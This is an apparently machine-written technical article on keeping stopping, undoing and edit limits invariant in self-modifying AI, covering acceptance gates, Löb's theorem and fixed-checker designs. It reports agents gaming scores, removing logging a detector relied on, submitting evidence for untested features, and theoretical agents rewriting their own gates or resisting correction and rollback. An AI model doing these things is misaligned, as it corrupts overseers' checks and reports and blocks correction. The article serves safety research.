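# Safety invariants for self-modifying AI systems: stopping, undoing and limiting change, and how to test for them

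## What self-modification is, and what it means for a property to survive it

A self-modifying AI system can change parts of itself that shape its later behaviour. Today this usually means a large language model with ordinary software around it: a prompt that tells the model what to do, tools it can call, a store of notes, and code that controls what runs when. Such a system may rewrite its prompt, add a tool, edit its code, or generate the data that will train the next version of its own model. If engineers have checked that the system has a property they care about, such as shutting down on command, the safety question is whether it still has that property after rewriting itself two hundred times.

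To answer this, we need to say what "the system" includes. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey by Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), describes an agent at time $t$ as a pair $(\theta_t, \Sigma_t)$, where $\theta_t$ is the model's weights and $\Sigma_t$ is everything around the model, namely prompts, memory, tools and control logic. The survey calls $\Sigma_t$ the scaffold, and many engineers call it the harness. A note that the agent saves for next week is part of the scaffold, but the running conversation and the half-finished plan are not part of the system, since the agent normally discards them when the task ends. A *version* of the system is its complete changeable state between one accepted change and the next.

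### The loop, and what it changes

Most self-modifying systems run the same loop. The model proposes a change, often after reading logs of its own failures. Test software then evaluates the changed version, typically on a batch of tasks. A procedure called the *acceptance gate* accepts or rejects the change based on that evaluation. The system runs the resulting version, and later proposals build on it. For example, Liu and Long (2026), in *Masked Erosion*, write the gate as a function $G(H, H'; B)$ that takes the old harness $H$, the new harness $H'$ and a fresh batch of tasks $B$, and returns "accept" or "reject". Under the simplest rule they study, which they call greedy, the gate accepts the new harness if it solves more of the batch than the old one.

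How much trouble a bad change causes depends largely on which part of the system it changed. Prompts and tools are text, so an engineer can compare the old file with the new one and restore the old one. Ren and colleagues therefore describe changes to the harness as fast and easily reversible. Memory is usually readable too, but errors in it can compound, and a poisoned note that the agent stores as a lasting update can keep influencing its behaviour long after the attack.

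A change to the weights is simple to revert if somebody kept the earlier checkpoint, but Ren and colleagues warn that a regression absorbed into the weights is notoriously hard to trace to any one cause. They add that training a model on its own successes favours average-case behaviour and often discards rare but important ways of recovering from errors, so every weight update needs new adversarial testing. They advise experimenting in the harness while feedback is noisy, and moving a behaviour into the weights only once it has proved stable.

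### Two systems that rewrite their own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that edits its own Python code. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a benchmark. The first agent had two tools, one for running shell commands and one for editing files. In each round, the program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few children. The parent studies the logs of its own test runs, proposes one new feature and writes it into its own code. The child then attempts ten benchmark tasks and, if these show that it can still edit code, a larger set. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, up from 20% for the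 first agent.

The gate in this system admits a child to the archive if it compiles and can still edit a codebase, even if it does not beat its parent. At rounds 4 and 56 the child scored below its parent, yet both children lie on the path to an agent that outperformed all its predecessors. A greedy gate, which admits only improvements, would have rejected both. The archive also preserves the lineage of every change, which allows rollback to an earlier version. The agents could not edit the model's weights, the upkeep of the archive or the selection of parents. Even so, in a side experiment one change earned a perfect score without solving the problem the score was meant to measure.

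The successor system moved the boundary of what is editable. In the Darwin Gödel Machine a fixed, hand-written step told each agent what to improve. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, put the part that solves tasks and the part that writes modifications into one program and let the system edit all of it. The initial instruction is a single line telling it to modify any part of the codebase. On one task, predicting whether a machine-learning conference had accepted a given paper, test accuracy rose from 0 to 0.71. (The zero exaggerates the gain, since the first agent merely failed to give its answers in the required format.)

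The researchers also took the part of the system that writes modifications from earlier runs, froze it, and applied it to grading mathematics solutions, a domain in which it had not been used. Within 50 rounds it produced agents that scored 0.62, whereas the original version of that part typically made no progress. Along the way, the system had built a performance tracker and a persistent memory without instructions to do so. The procedure that generates changes can therefore improve too, which makes it harder to predict from version 0 what kinds of change will later be proposed for acceptance.

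The agents could not modify the evaluator, the task data, the underlying model, the number of rounds or, in the main experiments, how parents were selected. The researchers say they fixed these parts of the loop for safety, to prevent evaluation gaming and to keep runs comparable. In a preliminary experiment, the agents could also modify parent selection. They replaced the initial random rule with more elaborate ones and reached an average score of 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random selection and 0.532 for the researchers' own rule, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The researchers propose letting agents modify more of the loop, including the evaluation itself, in future work.

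### Invariants and induction over versions

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) models self-modification with a transition operator $\Phi$. If $x$ is the code number of a program, $\Phi(x)$ is the code number of the program it turns itself into. Although the system rewrites itself, each program in the sequence $x, \Phi(x), \Phi(\Phi(x)), \dots$ is an unchanging mathematical object. In this model, a property survives self-modification if and only if every program in the sequence has it.

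An *invariant* is a property that holds in the first version and in every version reached from it by accepted changes. Nobody can establish one by inspecting the versions one at a time, because most of them do not exist yet. The argument has to go by induction. Write $I(v)$ for "version $v$ has the property":

1. $I(v_0)$ is true.
2. If $I(v)$ is true and the gate accepts the change from $v$ to $v'$, then $I(v')$ is true.
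3. Therefore $I$ is true of every version that accepted changes can reach.

The argument holds whether the versions form a single line or a branching tree, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine, because each version is a finite number of accepted changes away from $v_0$.

The Darwin Gödel Machine has a modest invariant of this sort: every agent in its archive compiles and has passed a test of editing a codebase. This is a weaker claim than that every agent can edit a codebase. The first agent met both conditions, and the gate discards any child that does not. The gate therefore establishes premise 2 by examining each child afresh. The alternative is to show that changes of a certain kind cannot destroy the property, whatever else they do, so that a version inherits it from its parent.

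*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) examines whether each new capability preserves the safety of the last, by re-running a set of automatic invariant checks at each of six releases. This is good evidence about those six releases. However, no number of past releases can establish Premise 2, because it covers every change that the gate would accept, including changes that nobody has proposed yet.

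*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) gives a small example of this induction. A learning program separates two classes of points with polynomials of degree at most $d$. It may raise $d$ by one whenever this increases its utility, a score that it computes from limited data. If the gate checks only that the utility goes up, $d$ can grow without limit. The family of curves can then become so flexible that the usual guarantees about learning from finite data no longer apply, even though every edit looked beneficial. If the gate also rejects any increase beyond some maximum $d_{\max}$, then "$d$ is at most $d_{\max}$" is true at the start and every accepted edit preserves it, so it remains true after any number of edits. The property "no edit raises the degree by more than one" holds in both cases, but it does not by itself bound $d$, because there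 is no limit on the number of edits.

### Where the induction breaks

Premise 2 is false if the gate accepts a change that destroys the property. Call this a *false acceptance*. So and colleagues show that it can happen without any malfunction. They gave an agent notes containing login credentials, some of which belonged to other people, and a harness with four written safeguards against using the wrong ones. One safeguard names the owner of each note, and another tells the agent to use a credential only if it matches the person making the request. As long as one safeguard is enough to block the harm, deleting another has almost no measurable effect in tests. Across their runs on this task, three of the gate rules accepted 32 such deletions. The accompanying test batches contained 114 tasks with a trap, and the new harness never caused harm in these tasks that the old one had avoided.

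The loss can appear later. In one run, a gate that checked every trap task in its batch for new harm accepted three deletions in a row. The final harness misused credentials in 2.5% of runs with the model it had evolved around, below the researchers' threshold of 5%. With a weaker model, the figure was 57.5%. An induction protects only the property that the gate checks. Here that property seems to have been low harm under the present model, while the harness gradually lost the property an operator would want, which is low harm even if a safeguard fails.

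The change of model in this experiment bypassed the gate, and the induction covers only changes that pass through it. So and colleagues found that protection depends on the harness and the model together. Two of the models they tried, Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 5.5, followed none of the four safeguards reliably. An operator who swaps the model therefore has a new version 0 and has to check premise 1 again.

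The induction can also fail because the gate changes. Premise 2 covers only one particular gate. If an accepted edit rewrites that gate, all later edits go through a different one, and nobody has shown that the premise holds for it. The edit that rewrites the gate may pass every test, because the version it produces still has the property. The next edit, which the old gate would have rejected, can then remove the property.

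*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) derives a general form of this worry for programs that can rewrite all of their own source. Some sequence of self-edits can rewrite any passage meant to encode a safety invariant. An evaluator that might veto such an edit is equally vulnerable, because its code is in the same source. Preserving an invariant unconditionally therefore requires a boundary outside the program, in an external runtime, hardware or an institution, that the program cannot write to. The result shows only that a damaging sequence of edits exists, and whether any actual system is likely to find it is a separate empirical question.

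Other work reaches a similar conclusion from learning theory. Wang and colleagues sort self-modifications into five kinds: changes to the system's learning rules, to what it can represent, to its architecture, to the computing substrate it runs on, and to the scheduler that selects and approves edits. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that training, written constitutions and runtime guardrails are incomplete safety measures as long as the agent has autonomy over its own learning machinery, including the layer that approves edits. In the induction, the repair is to add "the gate is still the original gate" to the invariant and have a *fixed checker*, code outside the system's reach, enforce it. Hyperagents already does part of this by leaving the evaluator outside the editable program.

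### Preconditions, postconditions, safety and liveness

Premise 2 is a claim about what an operation does to a state, and computer science has a standard notation for such claims, the Hoare triple, after the computer scientist Tony Hoare:

$$\{P\}\; C\; \{Q\}$$

It means that if $P$ is true before the operation $C$ runs, and $C$ finishes, then $Q$ is true afterwards. $P$ is the *precondition* and $Q$ the *postcondition*. For the program with the polynomials one would write

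$$\{d < d_{\max}\}\; d := d + 1\; \{d \le d_{\max}\}$$

For whole numbers $d$, this triple is true. It becomes false if the precondition is weakened to $d \le d_{\max}$, since the program might already be at the maximum. The precondition is therefore what the gate has to check before it lets the operation run. The inductive step as a whole is a triple with the invariant on both sides: $\{I \text{ and the gate accepts}\}\; \textit{apply the change}\; \{I\}$.

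The phrase "and $C$ finishes" means that $Q$ has to be true only if the operation ends, so an operation that runs forever satisfies every triple about it. The triple rules out a bad result but doesn't guarantee that there will be any result.

A *safety* property says that something bad never happens, and a *liveness* property says that something good eventually happens. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), which concerns gates that approve or block the individual actions of tool-using agents, defines safety using "bad prefixes". A bad prefix is a finite beginning of a run that already contains the violation, so nothing the agent does afterwards can repair it. A run is safe if it has no bad prefix. For example, a run has a bad prefix once the agent has emailed a customer's password to a stranger. Liveness properties have no bad prefixes, so no finite observation can refute them. If an agent is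 supposed to finish its task eventually, an observer who has waited for a week cannot rule out that it will finish on the eighth day.

The distinction between safety and liveness matters for testing because every test is finite. A test can detect a violation of a safety property, but not of a pure liveness property. The usual solution is to add a deadline. "Finishes within an hour" is a safety property because it fails at a definite moment. Invariants over versions are also safety properties, because the chain of changes leading to the first version without the property is a bad prefix. Promises of improvement tend to be liveness properties. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine gives every archived agent some chance of selection, so that any path to improvement stays open given enough computing power, and no run of 80 rounds could refute that claim.

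A system can also satisfy a safety property by doing nothing. A gate that rejects every edit preserves any invariant that version 0 satisfies. *What Can Be Enforced?* therefore requires a gate to be transparent as well as sound. A sound gate lets no bad prefix through, and a transparent gate never blocks or alters an action in a run that was already compliant. A self-modifying system needs a similar requirement, since otherwise it could preserve its invariants by no longer modifying itself.

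### An example agent

Consider a coding assistant that fixes bugs in a company's software and may also edit its own prompt, tools and code. Its state has four parts:

- `version`: the prompt, tools and code that it is running now;
- `archive`: its snapshots, which are stored copies of versions from which the operator can restore them;
- `budget`: the number of edits it may still make;
- `halted`: a flag that is true once someone has stopped it.

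There is one operation, *apply edit*. It takes a proposed edit and submits it to the gate. If the gate accepts, the operation stores a snapshot of the current version in the archive, installs the new version and lowers the budget by one. If the gate rejects, the current version stays in place. The assistant's operator wants three invariants:

- **Stopping:** the operator can stop the assistant, whichever version is running.
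- **Undoing:** the operator can return the assistant to any version it has been before.
- **Limits:** the assistant edits only the parts of itself that the operator has opened to editing, and makes no more edits than its original budget allows.

An edit is allowed to change only the first part of the state. If it could also delete a snapshot, top up the budget or clear the flag, all three sentences might be true until that edit and false afterwards, which is the same failure as with the altered gate. The sentence about stopping combines a safety property, that the assistant does nothing further once it has halted, with a liveness property, that it halts after the operator gives the command. Setting a deadline for halting makes the second a safety property too.

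## Who checks a change: the system itself or a fixed checker

The operator's three invariants hold only as long as something rejects the edits that would break them. The assistant could judge every proposed edit itself, including edits to the code that does the judging. Its judgement could then improve along with the rest of the system. Alternatively, the operator could use a fixed checker that the assistant cannot edit, so the checker stays as good or as bad as its engineers made it.

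### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine that takes self-checking about as far as it can go. Its initial program has two parts. One deals with the outside world by some ordinary method, which need not be very good. The other searches for proofs, working from axioms that describe how the hardware changes from one step to the next, the initial program, what the designers know about the environment, and a utility function. The utility function defines success, for example as the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life.

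The proof searcher generates candidate rewrites together with proofs about them. It can extend a proof only through a few built-in instructions, such as appending an axiom or applying an inference rule to two earlier lines, so every step is valid. It continues until it proves, in what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem, that carrying out a rewrite now leads to higher utility than leaving the program as it is. The machine then carries out the rewrite, which may replace any of its software, including the proof searcher.

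"Leaving the program as it is" means continuing to search, so the value of that option includes any better rewrites the search might find later. A rewrite passes only if it is better than waiting for those. Schmidhuber concludes that every accepted rewrite is globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the available resources. A greedy gate does not guarantee this, because it accepts a small gain now even if doing so rules out a larger one later.

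Schmidhuber's Gödel machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove to be one, even with unlimited computing power. Schmidhuber notes that in some environments, with some utility functions, it would never prove any change to be an improvement. A real machine would also have to find its proofs with limited time and memory. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) finds that practical systems have replaced such proofs with statistical estimates and benchmark scores. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber) approximates the ideal by estimating how well an agent's whole line of descendants will do, because an agent's own benchmark score is a poor guide to its potential for self-improvement.

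The target theorem is only about utility, so the gate protects an invariant only if the designers have written that invariant into the utility function. If the utility function gives no weight to the stop command, a rewrite that removes the command and saves a little computing time counts as an improvement, and the machine may be able to prove that it does.

### Why a system cannot vouch for an equally strong successor

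Some rewrites replace the part of the system that does the reasoning. To approve one, the old version has to predict how the new version will use its own proofs, and Löb's theorem (1955) makes this difficult.

Suppose that version $v$ reasons in a formal system $S$, a set of axioms and rules that includes ordinary arithmetic. Its proposed successor $v'$ reasons in the same $S$, only faster, and takes an action $b$ only after proving in $S$ that $b$ is safe. Write $\text{Safe}(b)$ for "action $b$ is safe" and $\text{Prov}_S(A)$ for "there is a proof of $A$ in $S$". Before handing over, $v$ would like to prove that everything $v'$ does will be safe. The obvious argument has three steps:

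1. If $v'$ takes action $b$, then $\text{Prov}_S(\text{Safe}(b))$.
2. If $\text{Prov}_S(\text{Safe}(b))$, then $\text{Safe}(b)$.
3. Therefore, if $v'$ takes action $b$, then $b$ is safe.

Step 1 follows from the code of $v'$. Step 2 looks harmless, because $v$ itself relies on whatever $S$ proves. But $v$ has to prove step 2 *within* $S$, and Löb's theorem restricts when it can do so:

$$\text{If } S \text{ proves } \big(\text{Prov}_S(A) \rightarrow A\big), \text{ then } S \text{ proves } A.$$

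In other words, $S$ can prove "if $S$ proves $A$, then $A$ is true" only for statements $A$ that it can prove anyway. So $v$ can prove step 2 for an action only if it can also prove directly that the action is safe. It would have to check every action $v'$ might take, one at a time, which would remove most of the benefit of a faster successor. Nor can $v$ prove step 2 for all statements at once, because those include $0=1$, and Löb's theorem would then give a proof of $0=1$.

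The theorem follows quickly from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose $S$ proves $\text{Prov}_S(A) \rightarrow A$, and let $T$ be $S$ with "not $A$" added as an axiom. Then $T$ proves that $S$ does not prove $A$, which is equivalent to saying that $T$ is consistent. Since $T$ proves its own consistency, it is inconsistent by Gödel's theorem. So "not $A$" contradicts $S$, and $S$ proves $A$.

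Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, describes a machine that may perform some action once it has verified a statement $A_0$. The machine builds an assistant that reasons in the same system $S$, and the assistant reports that it has proved $A_0$. From this report the machine can infer that $A_0$ is provable, but it cannot conclude that $A_0$ is true. It can still ask for the proof and check it line by line, even though it can predict the result. Löb's theorem thus rules out a general endorsement of proofs that nobody has seen yet, but still allows an existing proof to be checked.

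### Ways round the theorem, and what they cost

Much of the work on this problem goes back to a 2013 paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff on tiling agents. An agent tiles if it builds a similar or slightly better version of itself, which then does the same. Researchers call the difficulty with step 2 the Löbian obstacle.

One way around it is to let each successor reason in a weaker system. According to *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff showed that an agent can formally trust only an agent whose reasoning system is strictly weaker than its own. Let $S_0$ be a sound system, let $S_1$ be $S_0$ plus the assumption that whatever $S_0$ proves is true, let $S_2$ add the same assumption about $S_1$, and so on. A version that reasons in $S_{200}$ can approve a successor that reasons in $S_{199}$, but after 200 such steps the current version reasons in $S_0$, and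 the sequence has no weaker system for its successor to use.

This would matter less for the coding assistant than it might seem. Its operator has limited the number of edits anyway, and every system in the chain contains all of $S_0$, so the last version can still prove everything $S_0$ can, although it can no longer verify a successor. That loss is much more serious for a system that is supposed to improve indefinitely or adopt stronger axioms than it started with.

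Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also asked for something more modest than full trust. Suppose a system has proved that, for every number $n$, it can prove $A(n)$. They wanted the system to be able to conclude that $A(n)$ holds for all $n$. Weaver shows that no consistent system $S$ of this kind can have this property. Let $A(n)$ be "$n$ is not the code number of a proof of $0=1$ in $S$". The system can show that every instance is provable. If $n$ does not code such a proof, a finite computation confirms this, and if it does, $S$ is inconsistent and proves everything. If $S$ could then conclude that $A(n)$ holds for all $n$, it would have proved its own consistency.

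In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) use a model based on formal logic to show that naive ways of building in trust that the agent cannot prove either block self-modification or lead to the "procrastination paradox", in which an agent puts off an important task forever.

For example, suppose an agent must eventually install a security patch, and each day's version may postpone the job if it has proved that a later version will do it. Today's version reasons that tomorrow's version will either install the patch or have proved that a later one will. Since it trusts tomorrow's proofs, it concludes that the patch will be installed either way, and it postpones. Every later version reasons the same way, so no version ever installs the patch. "The patch is eventually installed" is a liveness property, so the error can't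 be seen on any particular day. A deadline prevents this, because the version running on the last day can't rely on a later one to install the patch.

Weaver's own proposal replaces truth with *assertibility*. $\Box A$ means that $A$ is assertible, which requires a perfect justification for asserting it. Weaver's axioms allow the step from $A$ to $\Box A$ but omit the general principle that $\Box A$ implies $A$. Adding that principle would lead to a contradiction through the sentence $L$, which says "$L$ is not assertible". If $L$ is true, then it is assertible, but $L$ says that it is not, so $L$ is false. By the added principle, $L$ would be true if it were assertible, so $L$ is not assertible. That is what $L$ says, so $L$ would be true as well as false.

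Without the principle, the contradiction disappears, and the system can prove in a single statement that all of its own theorems are assertible. A machine that may act whenever it has proved $\Box A_0$ can therefore act on its assistant's report. But it cannot infer "this is safe" from "it is assertible that this is safe". Weaver proves that the system never shows a false statement of arithmetic to be assertible, but this proof assumes that the underlying system $S$ is sound, which the machine has to accept without proof. The logic also lacks the law of excluded middle for statements about assertibility, so the machine cannot always argue that such a statement is either true or false.

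*Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2015) describes the general aim of this research as enabling an initial agent to reason reliably about its future versions, even if they are far more intelligent than it is. According to *A simple model of the Loebstacle*, a forum post about a sequence of agents that all use the same formal system, the agents in that paper consist of a suggester and a verifier. Another post, *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, says that the existing solutions handle the standard examples, the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox, but are "by no means satisfactory". This work concerns agents that act on formal proofs. Löb's theorem does not constrain a language model that approves a proposed edit because it looks fine on reading, since the model has proved nothing, but its approval also lacks the guarantee that a proof would provide.

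### Would a self-checking system keep its goals?

A system that predicts the results of its edits perfectly can still make bad edits if it evaluates those results by the wrong standard. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that intelligent systems will tend to preserve their goals, since a goal is more likely to be achieved if future versions of the system also pursue it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) works out when this is true.

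In their model, each action has two parts: what the agent does in the world, and which policy or utility function it will have at the next step. (A policy is a rule for choosing actions.) The agent can make any such change at any time. It picks the action with the highest value

$$Q = \mathbb{E}\big[\,u + \gamma V\,\big],$$

where $u$ is the utility of the next moment, between 0 and 1, $V$ is the value of everything after that, and $\gamma$, a number below 1, discounts the future. The formula leaves two things open. The agent could score the future with its present utility function or with the one it will have by then. It could also predict its later actions from its present policy or from the modified one.

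| Value function | Scores the future with | Predicts later actions from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the future utility function | either policy | rewrites its own goals |
| Ignorant | the present utility function | the present policy | indifferent to rewriting itself |
| Realistic | the present utility function | the modified policy | makes only harmless changes |

The hedonistic agent is the dangerous one. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with "always return 1". Under the hedonistic formula, this is the best possible move because it yields a total of $1/(1-\gamma)$, the maximum any agent can get, whatever happens on the board. The agent then has no reason to play well. In the worst case, its only goal is to survive so that it keeps receiving the maximum score, and an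 operator may find it hard to stop.

The ignorant agent can harm itself by accident. It predicts the future as if it will keep following its present policy, so replacing that policy doesn't change the value it predicts. It may therefore install a terrible policy as readily as keep a good one.

A realistic agent would leave the chess bug alone, because its current utility function counts wins, and a future self that gets the top score for any move would win fewer games. Everitt and colleagues prove that if the first policy is optimal by the realistic formula, every later policy chooses actions that are just as good by the original utility function. The proof is by induction over versions. A successor that would choose a worse action after some possible observation has a lower expected value today, so an optimal agent does not install it.

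Under this result, the agent keeps its original goals, whether or not they were the right ones. If the designers specified the utility function badly and want to correct it, the realistic agent will resist. It may also modify itself to stop learning if learning would change its utility function. The theorem does not cover tampering with the agent's inputs, such as altering the chess program to report wins that never happened. Resistance to correction is the most awkward of these problems for the coding assistant, because a realistic agent would try to prevent a rollback to a version with different goals.

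The theorem also assumes an agent that always finds the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, drop this assumption. They consider an agent whose choices at the start are worth at most $\varepsilon$ less than the best available. After $t$ steps of possible self-modification, its expected loss of future value can be as large as

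$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right),$$

up to a constant factor. The reason is discounting. A loss of $\delta$ at step $t$ looks like a loss of only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ from the first step, so the agent can choose a successor that will do badly later and still be within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum now. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the maximum value is 10, and the bound reaches it at step 67. From then on, it allows the agent to lose everything.

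Errors of knowledge are less dangerous in this model. If an agent optimises perfectly but has a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs or the wrong discount factor, it loses no more with the ability to modify itself than without it. If its utility function is off by at most 0.01 at each moment, its loss in the case above stays below 0.2, however long it runs. The agent keeps acting on its nearly correct knowledge and has no reason to install a successor that does worse when judged by that knowledge.

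Tětek and colleagues describe worst cases and do not predict that real agents will decline this fast. They also assume that no operator corrects the agent. Neither of the two papers is about language models, which have no explicit value function to look up in the table. Still, the guarantee for realistic agents assumes perfect optimisation, which no existing system achieves, so it gives an operator no grounds for relying on a system to preserve its own goals.

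### How a fixed checker avoids the obstacle

A fixed checker does not need step 2. It receives one proposed change, compares the resulting version with a specification that somebody else wrote, and accepts or rejects the change. The new version can use any kind of reasoning, because the checker never relies on the truth of what that version later proves. When the new version proposes another change, the same checker examines it. This is the line-by-line check in Weaver's example, carried out every time by a program that is never replaced.

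In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that programs able to inspect and modify themselves may change anything, as long as each modification comes with a proof that an independent kernel can verify. A simple system can verify a proof even if finding it takes a very clever one, so the proposer can become much smarter than the checker without causing trouble.

The fixed checker cannot prove its own soundness either, since Löb's theorem still applies to it. It doesn't need to, because it never approves its own replacement. Engineers outside the system have to convince themselves once, by whatever means they trust, that the checker is correct.

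A fixed checker can guarantee a property only if it can decide whether that property holds for a particular version. For example, it can easily check that an edit leaves the stop routine unchanged. To check that a version will never choose a harmful action, it would have to foresee that version's reasoning, which brings back the original problem. Properties of that kind need either a gate on each individual action or statistical evidence from tests, which can be wrong.

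### Three designs from 2026

Three systems published in 2026 have a fixed checker of some kind. They differ in what the checker examines.

The Infinity Machine is an agent that works on open research problems and may also edit its own prompts, tools, skills and memory. Ganesan (2026), in *Infinity Machine*, divides it into an editable *genome*, which holds whatever the agent might legitimately need to change, and a *kernel* that the agent cannot write to. The kernel holds everything that would let the agent change its own grade, including the scoring programs, the hidden test data, the archive, the budget and the gate.

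A proposed edit must first pass a file check. It may change at most 12 files, all of them in the genome, and must leave every byte of the kernel's files unchanged. The kernel then runs the edited system on two sets of tasks. It rejects the edit if the score on either set falls by more than 0.03, or if the edited system costs more than 1.5 times as much to run. If the score rises by more than 0.3, the kernel holds the edit for human review instead of activating it. This rule is sensible because a sudden large gain may well mean that the edit exploits a flaw in the scoring.

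In the reported campaigns, the gate evaluated only one edit, a set of four lessons that the system had drawn from its own runs. The score on one set of tasks rose from 0.927 to 0.944 and stayed at 1.000 on the other, but the cost doubled, so the kernel rejected the edit. All the discoveries that Ganesan reports therefore came from the original genome, and there is no evidence yet about what happens after the gate has accepted many edits.

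*Exo* (Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, lets an agent continually rewrite its own harness in the middle of a task. The agent edits the code with its ordinary tools, then submits it to a separate program, the *guardian*, which activates it only if it passes a check. Otherwise the old code keeps running. A protected layer keeps a history that the agent can add to but not delete from, and lets the operator roll back the code, the stored data and the working environment separately.

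In one long run in the online game RuneScape, the agent edited itself sixteen times. On AppWorld, a benchmark of requests in everyday apps, it passed 96.9% of the held-out tasks. An otherwise identical agent that could not edit itself passed the same share, but the self-editing agent's model cost was 61% lower. So a system can get better at its work even with a fixed checker.

Krentsel and colleagues prove two invariants by induction over transitions. The first is that nothing ever erases the protected history. The second is that if the initial code has some property $C$, and the guardian accepts only code that has $C$, then all code has $C$ when the guardian installs it. By default, the guardian checks only that the new code builds, so an edit that removed every safeguard from the assistant would pass as long as the code still built. The guardian also checks only replacements of the running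 code, so it would not catch a harmful note in the agent's memory. Neither proof applies to the development configuration, which leaves much of the system writable.

*Nidus* (Gorinevski, 2026) lets the rules themselves change. The system governs software projects in which language models do most of the work, including its own development. A single structured file holds each project's requirements, design and test evidence, and the rules they must satisfy, such as "every requirement has a trace to a component". Before saving any change to the file, a trusted kernel checks the proposed new version against all of the rules. Because the rules are in the same file, a change to them must also pass the current rules. Some rules are marked "immutable", and the kernel rejects any change that would remove or weaken them.

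Gorinevski tested this with three changes in a row. The kernel accepted a new immutable rule, rejected a requirement that violated it, and then rejected an attempt to remove the rule. In a larger test, Gorinevski deleted 49 elements from a trial project one at a time, and the kernel stopped only 32 of the deletions. The kernel allowed all ten deletions of rules because nobody had marked the project's rules as immutable. The other large gap concerned the connections between components, and a new rule has since closed it.

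A Gödel machine can also rewrite its own rules, but it has to search for proofs in a logic where the search may never end. Nidus avoids this by allowing only rules that the kernel can check in a bounded number of steps, such as whether a link exists or whether a number is below a limit. The kernel is still vulnerable because projects can import collections of rules, which may include new checking code that then runs as part of the trusted kernel. Gorinevski's guarantees depend on the people who write these collections being trustworthy.

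### What has to stay fixed

In all three designs, the program that makes the decision is out of the system's reach. This is not enough by itself. The checker's decisions also depend on several other things, and an edit to any of them can have the same effect as an edit to the checker:

- **The specification and the test data.** If an agent can rewrite the tests or read the hidden ones, it can pass without having the property. The Infinity Machine's kernel never places the hidden data where an agent could read it.
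- **The route by which new versions start running.** The proofs for Exo assume that every change to protected state goes through the protected layer. One administrator's password in the agent's working directory could make that false.
- **The records that the checker reads.** In an experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, one agent removed logging that a detector depended on, so the detector no longer reported the fault it was there to find.
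- **The link between the records and the events.** While building Nidus, one agent submitted test evidence for features that it had never tested. The kernel now runs the tests itself and computes a digital fingerprint of the test files, so an agent cannot simply declare that a test has passed.

### What is lost if the checker never improves

If a checker can't be changed, its mistakes can't be corrected. In The Infinity Machine, the operator had to correct the checker repeatedly. One task was to build the smallest possible neural network that can add numbers, scored by its number of adjustable parameters. Within two and a half minutes, an agent reduced the count to one by turning four of the parameters into constants in the program code. The operator then changed the counting rule, which gave the true count of five. Agents exploited lenient scoring in this way four times. If nobody had been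 able to change the scoring programs, every later version could have exploited the same flaws.

Ganesan also tried replacing the operator's review of new scoring programs with automatic checks. In three runs, agents chose a problem and wrote the scoring program. The kernel then tried the program on known cases, and a second agent attacked it. In one run, the program gave worse solutions higher scores, and none of the checks detected the error. They tested whether the program accepted valid solutions and rejected invalid ones, but not whether it ranked the valid ones correctly.

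A fixed checker also limits which improvements are accepted. The edit that doubled the Infinity Machine's costs may have been worth the money to somebody, and Ganesan calls that judgment a policy question for a human. A Gödel machine could in principle find and adopt a better way to evaluate changes, but a system with a fixed checker can at most suggest one to its operator.

The one kind of change a system could safely make to its checker by itself is adding a rule. If the new checker accepts only changes that the old one would also have accepted, every version reachable under the new checker was already reachable under the old one, so all the old invariants still hold. Nobody has to trust the system's reasons for adding the rule. Nidus uses this idea for its immutable rules, and Krentsel and colleagues suggest that an agent could propose additional tests for the guardian while somebody independent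 keeps control of the acceptance criteria.

Added rules can still do damage by blocking changes. A badly chosen immutable rule may block useful changes forever, and two rules that contradict each other block every change. Nidus checks for such contradictions when somebody imports a collection of rules, but this check doesn't catch a mistaken rule that is consistent with all the others.

Loosening a rule or replacing the checker with a better one may allow changes that the old checker would have rejected, so that decision has to come from outside the system. Either step also restarts the induction, so the operator has to establish both premises again for the new checker.

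## Specifying that a system can be stopped

The operator of the coding assistant wants to be able to stop it, whichever version is running. To test this, the operator has to decide how quickly the assistant must stop and what counts as stopping. Suppose the deadline is $k$ steps. The invariant is then that if the operator issues an authorised stop request at step $t$,

$$\text{act}(t') \text{ is false for every } t' > t + k,$$

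where $\text{act}(t')$ means that the assistant does something at step $t'$. This must be true in every version the assistant can reach, and it stays in force until the operator restarts the assistant.

The time limit for stopping starts when the operator issues the request. If it started when the assistant received the request, an edit that cut the connection would satisfy the invariant, because no request would ever arrive. The time limit must also carry over from one version to the next. Otherwise, an assistant that edited itself every few steps could keep resetting the limit and run forever.

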